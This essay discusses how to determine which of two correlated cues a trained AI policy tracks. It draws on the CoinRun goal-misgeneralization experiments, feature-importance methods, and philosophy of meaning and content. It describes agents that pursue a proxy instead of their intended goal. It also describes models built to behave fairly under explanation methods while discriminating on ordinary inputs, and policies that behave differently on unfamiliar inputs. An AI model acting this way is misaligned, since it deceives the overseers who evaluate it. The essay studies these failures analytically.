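# Settling which cue a policy tracks by its behaviour once target and proxy come apart

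## Why training behaviour cannot show which of two matched cues a policy tracks

Some features of the world may always occur together in the limited range of situations a machine-learning system learns from. Suppose a robot learns to fetch parcels from the red shelf of a warehouse, which is also the shelf nearest the door. Its behaviour there fits two descriptions, that it goes to red shelves and that it goes to shelves near doors, and in another building it might do either. Researchers who study how trained systems generalize want to know which description is correct. Philosophers have similarly asked what makes an animal's inner signal a signal of one thing when another thing always accompanies it.

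A policy is the rule by which a trained system maps observations to actions, or to probabilities of actions. A cue is a feature of the situation that the policy's behaviour might depend on. The target is the cue that the designers mean the policy to pursue. A proxy is another cue that accompanies the target in training but can be separated from it elsewhere. Roughly, a policy tracks a cue if its behaviour follows that cue when the cue varies independently of the others.

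Accounts differ on what makes it true that a policy tracks a particular cue. On one account, it depends on the policy's dispositions, meaning how it would respond under given conditions, whether or not those conditions ever occur. This account and its several rivals all start from the same difficulty, which is that as long as target and proxy never separate, the policy's behaviour looks the same whichever of them it tracks.

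### The CoinRun experiment

The standard experimental case is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform video game with levels generated by a program. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system to raise a numerical reward. The agent starts on the left of the level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns the only reward, 10 points. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the episode. Training covered 100,000 levels and 200 million time steps, so the agent could not succeed by memorizing a few routes.

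The trained agent reached the end of these levels competently. The experimenters then put the coin at a random accessible place. This is a decorrelating shift, a change that separates cues that went together in training. Agents from several training runs with different random seeds generally ran past the coin and carried on to the end of the level. They still avoided the obstacles, so their competent behaviour had not broken down under the shift, which would have been a capability failure. Langosco and colleagues classed the result as goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of something other than the target. Randomly selected recordings on the web page *coinrun videos* show the agent dodging monsters, going to the far end and earning nothing before the episode times out.

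Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of agents on mixtures in which some levels had randomly placed coins. When only 2% of levels were of this kind, agents missed the coin far less often in the test, and larger shares reduced the misses further. An agent in *coinrun videos* that trained with the coin anywhere in the right-hand fifth of the level also learned to fetch it wherever it lay. Unlike the original agent, these agents had trained in situations where going for the coin and going for the end of the level earn different rewards.

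A policy that ignored the coin would still sometimes run into it, so the experimenters also worked out a baseline for how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. The original agent missed the visible coin less often than this baseline predicts, so the coin had some influence on its behaviour, though the comparison does not show how. "It tracks the right-hand end" is a fair but simplified summary of what the agent mostly did. The right-hand end is also more than one cue, and the experimenters needed a further test, with a wall that the agent could pass through, to distinguish "move right" from "move to the wall".

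### Four rules that fit the same data

The difficulty is easier to see without coins, in a case small enough to write out in full. Let T (the target) and P (the proxy) be two yes-or-no cues, and let the policy give a yes-or-no response. In training, the cues are always either both present, when the correct response is yes, or both absent, when it is no.

A deterministic policy for this task assigns one of two actions to each of the four combinations of cues. Training determines the action for only two of those combinations. The policy can take either action in each of the other two, so four policies have a perfect training record.

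| Rule | Both present (seen) | Both absent (seen) | Only T present (unseen) | Only P present (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | yes | no | yes | no |
| P | yes | no | no | yes |
| T-or-P | yes | no | yes | yes |
| T-and-P | yes | no | no | no |

More data of the same kind does not help, because every new example has one of the two cue combinations already seen. Asking only whether the policy tracks the target or the proxy also leaves out half of the rules that fit the data, and adding a third matched cue greatly increases the number of such rules.

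CoinRun does not fit this table exactly. Moving the coin keeps both cues in the level but separates them, so the agent has to go to one before the other, whereas the unseen columns describe situations that lack a cue. The important similarity is that in both cases the candidates differ only on inputs that training left out.

Once training stops, the policy's weights (the system's adjustable numbers) no longer change, so its response to every possible input is fixed, either as an action or as a set of probabilities. This includes its responses to inputs that were absent from training, even if nobody ever tests them. The ambiguity is in what the training record can show about those responses.

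### Two readings of "if the cue had been different"

Asking which cue made a difference does not settle the matter from training inputs alone. Behaviour counterfactually depends on a cue if it would have been different had the cue been different, but "had T been absent" has two readings. If we let the rest of the situation change along with T, as it does in training, P is absent too and all four rules switch from yes to no. If we remove T and keep P, the rules T and T-and-P switch to no, while P and T-or-P stay at yes. Changing one cue alone therefore separates the rules, but it describes an input that the training distribution never contained.

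Researchers who measure how much each input feature matters to a model face the same choice. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) contrasts two ways of averaging a model's output when only some features are known. A conditional measure fills in the unknown features with values that usually occur alongside the known ones, while an interventional measure draws them from a distribution that breaks the correlation between known and unknown features.

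Suppose each cue in the small table is present half of the time. On the conditional measure, all four rules have the same expected rate of yes, which is 1 given that T is present and 1 given that P is present. On the interventional measure, the rates differ. When T is held present and P is drawn independently, the rate is 1 for the rules T and T-or-P, and one half for P and T-and-P. When P is held present and T is drawn independently, the rate is 1 for P and T-or-P, and one half for T and T-and-P. Together, these two rates identify each rule, and all the information that distinguishes the rules comes from the unseen boxes.

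Kumar and colleagues call the choice between conditional and interventional measures a catch-22. A conditional measure can credit a feature even if changing that feature alone does not affect the output. An interventional measure needs the model's output on inputs unlike its training data, about which the model has learned little. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) raise the second problem with methods that shuffle one feature across a data set. Shuffling can produce cases such as retired children, to which the model can only extrapolate. One of their remedies is to shuffle only the part of a feature that the other features do not predict, after a transformation that keeps the new points close to the data.

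This method helps when two features are strongly correlated, as in the example with a correlation of 0.95, because each still varies somewhat independently of the other. When two cues match perfectly, knowing P fixes T and leaves nothing to shuffle, so the method would give both cues an importance of zero under all four rules.

Behaviour on unfamiliar inputs can still be a poor guide to behaviour on ordinary ones. Kumar and colleagues cite a demonstration in which researchers built models that discriminated illegally on ordinary inputs but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that a common explanation method uses, so the explanations made the models look fair. Someone who wants to explain ordinary predictions therefore has a reason to stay close to the data. But when two cues are matched in training, data close to the training distribution cannot show which one the policy tracks.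 The claim that a policy depends on T and not on P is partly a claim about how it behaves outside that distribution. The rival views disagree about whether its behaviour there also shows what it was tracking during training.

### When each cue is enough by itself

Changing one cue at a time can miss cues that the policy uses. Suppose the frozen policy outputs yes whenever T or P is present. When both are present, removing T alone leaves the output at yes, and so does removing P alone. By the counterfactual test, the output depends on neither cue, yet the policy uses both, because removing them together changes the output to no.

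Philosophers call this overdetermination. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives the stock example of two simultaneous fatal shots. If either gunman had held fire, the victim would still have died, yet few people would conclude that neither shot was a cause.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that the same structure distorts research on neural networks. To find the parts of a network that produce some behaviour, researchers commonly alter a part and record whether the output changes. This practice is based on the philosopher David Lewis's 1973 account, in which an event E causally depends on C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. Lewis later noted that such dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary. Mueller points out that tests of this kind systematically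 miss causes when several parts each suffice for the same effect. He is writing about inner components such as neurons, but the logic also applies to cues, since in both cases a function has several inputs and any one of them can be enough for the output.

This kind of redundancy is common in practice. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reviews cases in language models where backup components take over when experimenters disable the primary ones, and warns that disabling a single component can understate or overstate its role.

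Experimenters can guard against this mistake by restoring components as well as removing them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) works through an imaginary network of three components. If the output needs only A or B, knocking out just one has no effect, but restoring either after both are knocked out brings the output back. If the output needs both A and B, knocking out either one changes it, and restoring only one is not enough to bring it back. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves more generally that removal tests cannot recover complete "or" structures and restoration tests cannot recover complete "and" structures.

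The problem is easier to solve when there are only two yes-or-no cues. Removing T from a situation that has both cues produces the same input as adding P to a situation that has neither. Both procedures therefore test the same unseen combination, but they compare it with different starting points. An experimenter who has tried removing each cue separately, and who knows from training that the response is no when both are absent, can work out the rule. If neither removal changes the response, that points to T-or-P. It would be a mistake to conclude that the policy does not use a cue just because removing it changed nothing. This mistake is harder to avoid in a real network or a natural image, where there are many candidate cues and nobody can try every joint removal.

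Overdetermination is closely related to preemption, and no experiment on these two cues can tell them apart. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* explains that in preemption, two routes to an outcome would each have been sufficient, but only one operates and the other is prevented from operating. For example, a policy might compute its response from T whenever T is present, and from P only when T is missing. It gives the same responses as T-or-P in all four boxes. Any difference between the two policies lies in how they arrive at the response.

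### The ambiguity stated formally

So far the training record has been a list of correct responses. In reinforcement learning it is a record of rewards, and the matching definition compares objectives. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same set of optimal policies on every training distribution. In symbols, with S for the set of training distributions and Opt for the set of policies that maximize an objective's expected value:

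Opt(U, σ) = Opt(U′, σ) for every σ in S.

The small table meets this condition. Let U assign 1 to a response that agrees with T, and let U′ assign 1 to a response that agrees with P. A deterministic policy maximizes U on the training inputs if it responds yes when both cues are present and no when neither is, whatever it would do on other inputs. Exactly four policies qualify, the four rows of the table, and the same four maximize U′. So the rule P is optimal for the objective "follow T" as long as training never separates the cues. CoinRun also meets the condition if the proxy objective rewards reaching the spot where the coin lies in training. An objective that rewarded every step to the right would need a separate check.

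An example in Friedl and colleagues shows how easily this arises outside games. Developers train an agent to judge whether pieces of code are correct, using a human engineer's labels, all of which happen to be right. The goals "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" then have the same optimal policies on the training set, but they call for different answers on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

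Friedl and colleagues derive an impossibility result from the definition. It concerns training methods that might return any agent that is optimal on the training distributions. If the environment is ambiguous between the intended objective and another that diverges substantially from it elsewhere, such a method may return an agent that pursues the other objective on new distributions. The result shows that this can happen but does not quantify how often.

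Langosco and colleagues define the probability that a policy is pursuing a reward R, given an observed trajectory, as proportional to the prior probability of R times the probability of that trajectory for an agent pursuing R. They apply this definition to trajectories from the test environment, but it can also be applied to training levels in which two rewards give every possible trajectory the same total. On a standard model, in which a trajectory's probability depends only on its total reward, each trajectory is then equally probable under both rewards. Observing more training trajectories therefore never moves the odds between the two rewards from their prior value.

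The same paper links the problem to inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward from behaviour. Some ambiguities in the inferred reward would remain after any experiment, because rescaling a reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The ambiguity between matched cues, however, could be resolved by testing the policy in situations where the cues differ.

In principle, very few situations in which target and proxy differ are enough to distinguish them. If 2% of CoinRun levels have a randomly placed coin, the two objectives no longer share their optimal policies, and the definition is no longer met. But training rarely finds an exact optimum. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) examine the consequences in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal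 for the target.

This condition is one-way, so it is weaker than the equality above. Their running example is a mouse in a maze, with cheese as the target and a corner as the proxy. If the cheese lies in the only corridor to the corner, the best route to the corner also collects the cheese, so the level gives no training signal against the proxy. The optimal policies for the two goals still differ, because a mouse that stops at the cheese achieves the target without reaching the corner.

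Suppose all returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let α be the share of training levels that distinguish the goals. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can lose at most α on average. If training only gets within ε of the best possible score, and α is no larger than ε, this policy can count as a success.

This is compatible with the large effect of 2% in CoinRun, since the theorem concerns what training permits and does not account for the learner's inductive biases. The 2% figure is also not a general threshold. In a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the cheese was placed at random within a region in the upper right corner, and the agent kept using location as a proxy until that region was quite large.

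When the training data omit some combinations of the two cues, the learner determines how the policy behaves on them. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves this for a small two-layer network whose true task requires combining inputs by "exclusive or", while a simpler, irrelevant feature also predicts the answer. When that feature's correlation with the answer is as strong as possible, it inevitably comes to dominate.

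Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects in mazes. Each training goal had a fixed colour and a fixed shape, so colour and shape were matched cues. They then offered every agent 276 pairings of objects, with 100 episodes for each pairing, and recorded which object it reached first. Training had placed no constraint on these choices, but one score per object for each agent was enough to predict which of two objects the agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs.

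Shape usually influenced the agents' behaviour more than colour did, and goals from an earlier stage of training still showed in their behaviour after a second stage with a different goal. All the agents had the same network design and training algorithm, and Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to the network design.

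## The view that behaviour after the cues separate fixes the answer

If training behaviour cannot show which of two matched cues a policy tracks, a natural proposal is to look at what the policy does, or would do, once the cues separate. On this view, the CoinRun agent tracks the right-hand end of the level because it goes there when the coin lies somewhere else. The argument runs as follows:

1. A frozen policy has a definite response to every input it can receive, including inputs it has never met.
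2. Some of these inputs separate the target from the proxy, so the policy already has dispositions for separated cues before anyone tests it.
3. To track a cue is to follow it when it varies independently of the other cues.
4. Therefore, the policy's dispositions can fix which cue it tracks, even where its training behaviour does not.

The claim about frozen policies is the easiest to defend. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent used a network without memory that received one image at a time, so the current image alone determined the probability of each action. A network with memory also has definite action probabilities, but they depend on the whole history of images. Once we specify the level and the rules of the game, the policy's probabilities determine how often it will reach the coin first.

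The definition of tracking is more open to dispute. Someone who thinks that tracking depends on how the network computes its response, or on how training shaped it, can accept everything about frozen policies and still reject the conclusion. The conclusion is also limited, because dispositions settle only which of the four rules in the small table a policy embodies. If that rule is T-or-P, neither "it tracks the target" nor "it tracks the proxy" describes the policy well.

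### What makes the answer true and what reveals it

People who appeal to behaviour under separated cues may be making either of two claims. The constitutive claim is that the policy's dispositions make it true that it tracks the proxy, so a test has no further fact to uncover. The evidential claim is that the behaviour is a good sign of which cue the policy tracks, whatever makes this true. A researcher who believes that tracking consists in some inner mechanism can still run the CoinRun test, much as a doctor can diagnose an infection from a high temperature without thinking that the temperature is the infection.

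A few tests only sample a policy's dispositions, and different sets of dispositions could produce the same outputs in those tests. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) makes this point about evaluating AI systems. This limits what the tests reveal, but it is no objection to the claim that a policy's dispositions constitute its tracking one cue rather than the other, because the policy has those dispositions whether or not they are tested.

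Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give an example in which an observer cannot predict an agent's choice, even though the agent's internal model determines it. A medical AI chooses between two treatments to maximize an outcome that blood pressure also affects. It has learned the exact effects of both treatments on its patients. It then meets patients whose blood pressure a second drug has fixed at one value. Bellot and colleagues describe two internal models that agree perfectly on the original patients. For the new patients, one model gives the treatments expected scores of 0.2 and 0.8, and the other gives them 0.8 and 0.4, so the AI would make opposite choices. The original data narrow the range of possible differences between the two scores, but an observer with only these data cannot rule out either choice.

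A claim about which cue a policy tracks must also specify the stage of training. The finished policy has the same weights in training levels and test levels, so on the dispositional view it tracks the same cue in both. But the weights changed during training, so a copy saved halfway through has its own dispositions and may track something else. Tests of the finished policy therefore support a claim about what it tracks now, including what it would track in a training level. Researchers would have to test the saved copies to find out what earlier versions tracked.

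### Nozick's tracking conditionals

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the word "tracks" a precise use in the theory of knowledge. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an extract from a book of 1981, considers a person who truly believes some statement p. The belief tracks the truth of p if two conditionals hold:

- If p were not true, the person would not believe p.
- If p were true, the person would believe p.

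The second conditional adds a requirement even when p is true and the person believes it, because it also covers nearby situations in which p is true. Nozick imagines psychologists who keep a man in a tank and stimulate his brain so that he believes he is in a tank. The first conditional holds because he would not believe this if he were not in the tank. The second fails because the psychologists could easily have given him some other belief while he was in it, so his belief does not track the truth.

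To apply this to policies, we can replace the belief with a response and the fact with a cue. An agent's movements then track the coin if the agent would go to a place if the coin were there, and would not go there if the coin were elsewhere. The form of the conditionals carries over, but Nozick's choice of situations does not. He counts only the situations that would or might arise if p were false, and ignores more distant ones. In one of his examples, a driver identifies a real barn by its appearance. If the region is full of papier-mâché barns, he might have been looking at a fake and would still have believed it was a barn, so he does not know that it is one. If the only fakes are in another country, they are irrelevant, and he may well know that it is a barn.

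The training levels of CoinRun resemble the countryside without fakes. The program that generated them always put the coin at the end, so if the coin had been in a different place, the end of the level would have been there too. If we consider only such levels, an agent that goes to the end satisfies both of Nozick's conditionals for the coin. The agent would then count as tracking both cues in training. This may be true in Nozick's sense, but it does not help us choose between them. The dispositional argument therefore has to add that the cues vary independently, which takes it outside the situations that training would have produced.

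### Plus, quus and the finitude objection

The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a similar problem about meaning in 1982, in a book on Wittgenstein. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets it out with an example from arithmetic. Suppose that someone has never added numbers as large as 57. She now meets the sum 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus":

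x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

All her past answers fit both functions, just as a perfect training record fits both rule T and rule P. The sceptic asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant plus. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* stresses, this question is about what constitutes her meaning, and the sceptic grants that her memory and arithmetic are faultless.

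The dispositional reply is that she meant plus because she was already disposed to answer 125 before she met this sum. Few philosophers think that past use alone could settle what she meant. According to *The Rule-Following Considerations*, Kripke's rejection of the dispositional reply is much more controversial.

Kripke's main objection to this view that bears on matched cues is that a person's dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it agrees with addition for every pair of numbers small enough that she has any disposition to add them, and gives 5 for all larger pairs. Both functions then fit every answer she would ever give. Asking what she would answer with a vastly larger brain does not help, because nobody knows what such a person would do. If we stipulate that she would carry out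 her intention to add, we assume what the dispositions were supposed to establish.

One response is that finite objects have infinitely many dispositions. Yamada (2010), in *Rule Following*, points out that a sugar cube would dissolve in water in Los Angeles, New York, Bucharest or anywhere else with ordinary conditions. Simon Blackburn similarly argues that a glass is disposed to break in places it could never reach, and that a person might have an extended disposition to give the sum of numbers she could never read. Paul Boghossian replies that we can imagine the glass breaking near Alpha Centauri without changing the glass, but that to imagine a person adding numbers of any length, we would have to give her a brain that no human could have.

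Yamada agrees that people cannot conform to the addition rule for every pair of numbers. He argues that they can still master addition, because the written method consists of a few rules for handling one digit at a time, and people can master these without being able to finish every sum. This is a plausible account of what teachers look for. As an answer to Kripke, it faces an objection that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes to Blackburn, who also appeals to the procedures a person is disposed to use. Using a procedure already involves following a rule, so it cannot explain what following a rule consists in.

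Kripke also objects that a person may be disposed to make mistakes, which bears on how to tell whether a policy's behaviour shows which cue it tracks or only a failure of competence. His remaining objection is that what someone means by "plus" determines how she ought to answer, while a disposition only determines how she will answer. This objection has much less force against a dispositional account of cue tracking, because saying that an agent tracks the right-hand end does not imply that it ought to go there. The standard for what it ought to do comes from the designers, who wanted it to fetch the coin.

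### Which of a network's responses count

The finitude objection is also much weaker for an image network. Suppose a network receives colour images of 64 by 64 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. Each input is a list of 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers. If each number has 256 possible values, there are 256^12,288 possible images, or roughly 10^29,592. None of them is too large for the network, which performs the same operations on every one. Kripke's redefinition of quus relies on questions that the speaker has no disposition to answer. This network has a response to every input, so a function like quus could not diverge from the one it computes without contradicting at least one of those responses.

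The objection keeps its force when the task has no upper limit, as addition does. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, tested language models on additions longer than those in their training data. Accuracy was nearly perfect within the training range and collapsed beyond it. Barman and colleagues also ask how anyone could know that a model has a plus disposition and not a quus disposition. Their results show why it is unwise to infer this from success within the training range. But this is a problem for the evidential claim. The models did have definite dispositions for longer sums, and the tests showed that these were not dispositions to give the right answer.

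The image network has too many responses. Almost all of the 10^29,592 possible images look like random static. The network assigns probabilities to actions for these too, but they contain no coin to go to and no wall to stop at. If every image counted equally, responses to static would far outweigh everything the policy does in recognizable levels. We would therefore still need a way to select the relevant inputs, because a complete list of the policy's responses does not identify them.

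Jared Warren has proposed such a selection for human speakers. He holds that a person means addition if she is stably disposed to give the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations, where she is clear-headed and nothing interferes with her thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this description of normal situations does not rule out that she means some other function and is getting the answers wrong. Ruling this out seems to require adding that she means addition, which would make the account circular.

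An account of cue tracking would be circular in the same way if it counted only the images on which the policy reveals what it tracks. It can avoid this by describing the relevant inputs in terms of the game, without mentioning the policy. For example, they might be all the levels that the CoinRun program could generate if it placed the coin independently of the end wall. The answer is then relative to a class of situations, and it also depends on how the two cues are separated, which can be done in several ways.

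We also have to decide how consistently a policy must follow the cue within the chosen class. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes David Manley and Ryan Wasserman's analysis, on which an object has a disposition if it would respond in the relevant way in a suitable proportion of cases. The suitable proportion depends partly on the context in which someone ascribes the disposition. An agent could therefore be disposed to go to the right-hand end even if it sometimes stops at the coin.

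Artificial descriptions of the cue remain possible even then. Someone could say that the policy tracks "the right-hand end in proper levels and the brightest pixel in static". If only proper levels count, this description fits as well as the ordinary one. The philosopher David Lewis's answer to Kripke suggests a reason to reject it. Lewis thought that adding is a more natural thing to intend than quadding, which is "worse by a disjunction". Boghossian doubts that the naturalness of physical properties extends to mathematical functions. This doubt is less serious for coins and walls, but the appeal to naturalness still relies on something beyond the policy's dispositions.

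### How separated tests change the odds

Langosco and colleagues' definition of a probability over goals offers a way to put numbers on the evidential claim. They distinguish the intended objective, which is the reward the designers chose, from the behavioural objective, which is the reward the policy appears to optimize. In symbols, their definition for a behavioural objective R and a trajectory τ is

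P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R) × P(R),

where P(R) is the prior and ∝ means "is proportional to".

Suppose two candidates, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end, have equal priors. The odds are still even after a million training episodes.

Now suppose the experimenters separate the cues. An agent that pursues the end goes there first with probability 0.9, and an agent that pursues the coin does so with probability 0.1. If the agent goes to the end first, the odds that it pursues the end rise by a factor of 0.9/0.1 = 9. After five such results, the odds are 9^5 = 59,049 to 1.

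The probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 can come from a standard model in which the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. If only two trajectories are possible, the agent takes the better one with probability 0.9 when its total reward is higher by ln 9, or about 2.2.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **Independent tests.** The experimenters have to use five different levels. If a deterministic policy goes through the same level five times, it does the same thing each time, and the last four runs add no evidence.
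- **Equal priors.** If the coin had started as the favourite by 1,000 to 1, five tests would leave the odds at about 59 to 1 in favour of the end.
- **A complete list of candidates.** "Move right" and "move to the end wall" might both predict the same five results, in which case the odds between them would not change. In the test with a permeable end wall, the agent carried on through on all 114 occasions when it reached the wall, which favours "move right".

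The list of candidates matters even more when the results disagree. If four tests favour the end and one favours the coin, the odds are still 729 to 1 for the end. But a policy that responds to both cues, which the calculation left out, might explain these results better than either candidate.

A useful prior over objectives is hard to define in practice, and Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the computation soon becomes intractable in large environments. They did it only in a small grid, where every accessible square was a possible goal. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) applies a related method to language models. It infers a probability distribution over reward functions from pairs of outputs, and uses the distribution's spread to measure how uncertain the reward remains given the data. In the example above, the spread would stay at its maximum throughout training and almost disappear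 after five tests with the cues separated.

These odds do not support the constitutive claim over its rivals. Someone who thinks tracking depends on an inner mechanism can use the same formula, but needs a reason to believe that a policy with the proxy mechanism goes to the proxy nine times out of ten. On the constitutive claim, a strong connection between tracking the proxy and going to it follows from what tracking is.

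### Does the test create the fact it reports?

In training, the CoinRun agent never had to choose between the coin and the end of the level. A critic might say that the experimenters forced this choice on it and then described the result as something that had been true all along.

But running a frozen policy does not change its weights. The test causes a particular run to the end of the level, but the policy was already disposed to make that run when training stopped. We ordinarily think of fragility in the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an object's actual behaviour is never necessary for it to have its dispositions. A glass can be fragile even if nobody ever strikes it, and if a blow does shatter it, it was already fragile.

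The critic would be right about some tests. If a policy keeps learning during testing, the rewards in the test levels can change what it tracks. A policy with memory may carry information from one episode to the next even if its weights are frozen, so researchers should reset the memory between tests. Philosophers also discuss finks, which change a disposition just as it is about to show itself, and masks, which prevent it from showing. Both matter for deciding whether a policy follows a cue but has failed to reach it.

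A frozen policy is easier to study than a glass in one respect, because researchers can copy it exactly and run the copy in as many situations as they like. Striking a glass may destroy it, and we learn that glasses are fragile largely from the ones that have broken.

The comparison with a fragile glass is weaker in other respects. We know roughly how to test whether a glass is fragile, although it is unclear whether twisting and shaking count as well as striking. With a policy, people can reasonably disagree about which of its many responses are relevant. More importantly, when we say that an agent was following the right-hand end during training, we make a claim about what it was doing at the time, which we don't do when we call a glass on a shelf fragile.

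### Can behaviour elsewhere bear on what happened in training?

This difference leads to a second objection. Even if the agent was always disposed to run past a displaced coin, the original training levels contained none. It is not obvious that its response to displaced coins is evidence about the episodes in which the coin was at the end.

One answer is that the claim "it was following the end and not the coin" already goes beyond the record of those episodes, which shows only that the agent ran to the right and reached the coin. Suppose a shopkeeper has only ever put red apples on a scale, and we want to know whether the readings depended on weight or colour. Weighing a green apple is a sensible way to find out, because the same mechanism produced the earlier readings. Similarly, the network weights that produce the agent's response to a displaced coin also produced the finished policy's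 responses in the training levels.

This answer assumes that the policy works in the same way in both kinds of level. But a policy could first check whether an image looks like its training data, then find the coin and go to it if so, and otherwise go to the right-hand end. In every level, it would end up in the same place as a policy that always heads for the end. This is somewhat plausible, since the models that Kumar and colleagues describe behaved differently on ordinary inputs and on the artificial inputs used to explain the models.

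The constitutive claim implies that the policy with the check tracks the right-hand end even in training levels, where its computation locates the coin and never uses the end. A defender can accept this and hold that tracking depends only on the overall pattern of responses. Or the defender can make only the evidential claim, that tests separating the cues usually reveal what a policy was using, because ordinary training rarely produces a check of this kind. That may be true, but it is an assumption about how networks work inside, and behaviour alone could not confirm it here because the two policies behave identically.

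Yamada's distinction between conforming to a rule and following it helps clarify the disagreement. A sugar cube conforms to the rule "dissolve when in water" but does not follow it. If tracking a cue is like conforming to a rule, a policy's pattern of responses is enough to settle which cue it tracks, but if tracking is more like following a rule, how the policy arrives at those responses also matters.

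## The views that training history or inner mechanism fixes the answer

If tracking a cue is more like following a rule than conforming to one, a policy's responses alone can't settle which cue it tracks. The answer might depend on the training that gave the policy its weights, or on the computation that runs when it acts. Philosophers developed the historical view mainly to account for thoughts and animal signals, which raise the same puzzle about competing cues.

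### The disjunction problem

Suppose a certain brain state occurs in a person whenever she sees a dog. On a simple causal theory, the state is about dogs because dogs cause it. But a fox in poor light may cause it too. We would like to say that she has then mistaken a fox for a dog, which requires the state to be about dogs only. The causal theory gives no reason to prefer this to saying that the state is about dogs-or-foxes and she made no mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Jerry Fodor gave this "disjunction problem" its best-known form in 1984.

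The CoinRun agent raises the same problem. When it runs past a displaced coin, we have to decide whether it made a mistake about coins or correctly went to the right-hand end.

One early answer was to count only the causes that operate in normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view. This does not help with CoinRun, because the natural choice for normal conditions is the training levels, where the coin is always at the end.

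In 1981 the philosopher Fred Dretske suggested that a state's content depends on the information it carried while the person was learning to use it. He held that a state carries the information that a dog is present only if the probability of a dog, given the state, is 1. Martínez (2010), in *A Naturalistic Account of Content and an Application to Modal Epistemology*, objects that nothing marks where learning stops, and that no state is likely to match its object perfectly even during learning. CoinRun suits Dretske's account unusually well, since training stopped at a definite step and the two cues matched perfectly. But any state that occurred only near the coin in training also occurred only near the end of the level. Both probabilities were 1, so the information the state carried during learning doesn't determine which cue it represents.

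### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own answer, published in 1987 and refined in 1990, is that some causal connections depend on others. Foxes cause the state only because dogs do. If dogs stopped causing it, foxes would stop too, but if foxes stopped, dogs would still cause it. The state is about dogs because its connections with other causes depend on its connection with dogs, and not the other way round.

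We can compare how much the finished CoinRun agent relies on the coin and on whatever shows it which way is right. If we removed its sensitivity to the coin, it would presumably still run right, as it mostly does when the coin is elsewhere. But little would remain to take it to the coin if we removed its sensitivity to direction. This favours the view that the agent tracks the right-hand end, which matches its behaviour.

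Asking about training gives the opposite answer, because the agent would not have learned to run right if the coin had earned nothing. But Fodor meant a dependence among connections that hold now, so the order in which they arose does not matter. His theory is closer to the dispositional view than to the historical one, and it has a similar limit. In a policy that responds to T-or-P, each connection would survive the loss of the other, so the theory does not pick out either cue.

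### What a frog's signal is about

Teleosemantic theories explain content by biological function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, their supporters usually take a thing's function to be what it, or things of its type, were selected for doing in the past. A thing can therefore have a function it is unable to perform, as when a damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin but secretes none. Similarly, a state can be about one thing even if the animal is disposed to produce it in response to another, so these theories allow for error.

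The standard example is a frog that snaps at any small dark moving thing. Its ancestors survived because enough of these things were flies. If the signal behind the snap is about flies, a frog that swallows a lead pellet has made a mistake. But in the frog's past, flies, food and small dark moving things occurred together, so selection for catching one seems to have been selection for catching all three.

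Ruth Millikan looks at the "consumer" of a signal, which is whatever responds to it. According to *Teleosemantics* (2016), the behaviour of the monkeys that hear an alarm call determines what the call is about. Swallowing benefits a frog only if it swallows food, so on this approach the frog's signal is about food. On Karen Neander's theory, by contrast, as Collier summarizes it in *Seeing Past Causes*, a simple state is about whatever it has the function of being caused by. The frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement, which suggests that its signal is about small dark moving things.

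Martínez argues that there are problems with defining a signal's content either by what is useful or by what the animal can detect. The first approach makes an animal's mating signal about a fertile mate that will not die before reproducing. The second puts the content too close to the sense organs. He proposes that the signal is about the natural cluster of properties that includes both the useful and the detectable ones, along with whatever makes those properties keep occurring together.

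Philosophers have not settled the matter. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen attempts to answer Fodor's version of the objection and reports a consensus that none is convincing.

### The CoinRun agent as a coin-seeker that misfires

None of this applies to artificial systems if only evolution can supply functions, but many supporters of teleosemantics accept other sources. Dretske held that conditioning can give a state a function during an animal's life. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes Nicholas Shea's theory as allowing functions to also come from learning, design and the stabilizing of successful behaviour. Reinforcement learning is similar enough to conditioning to count as a source of functions.

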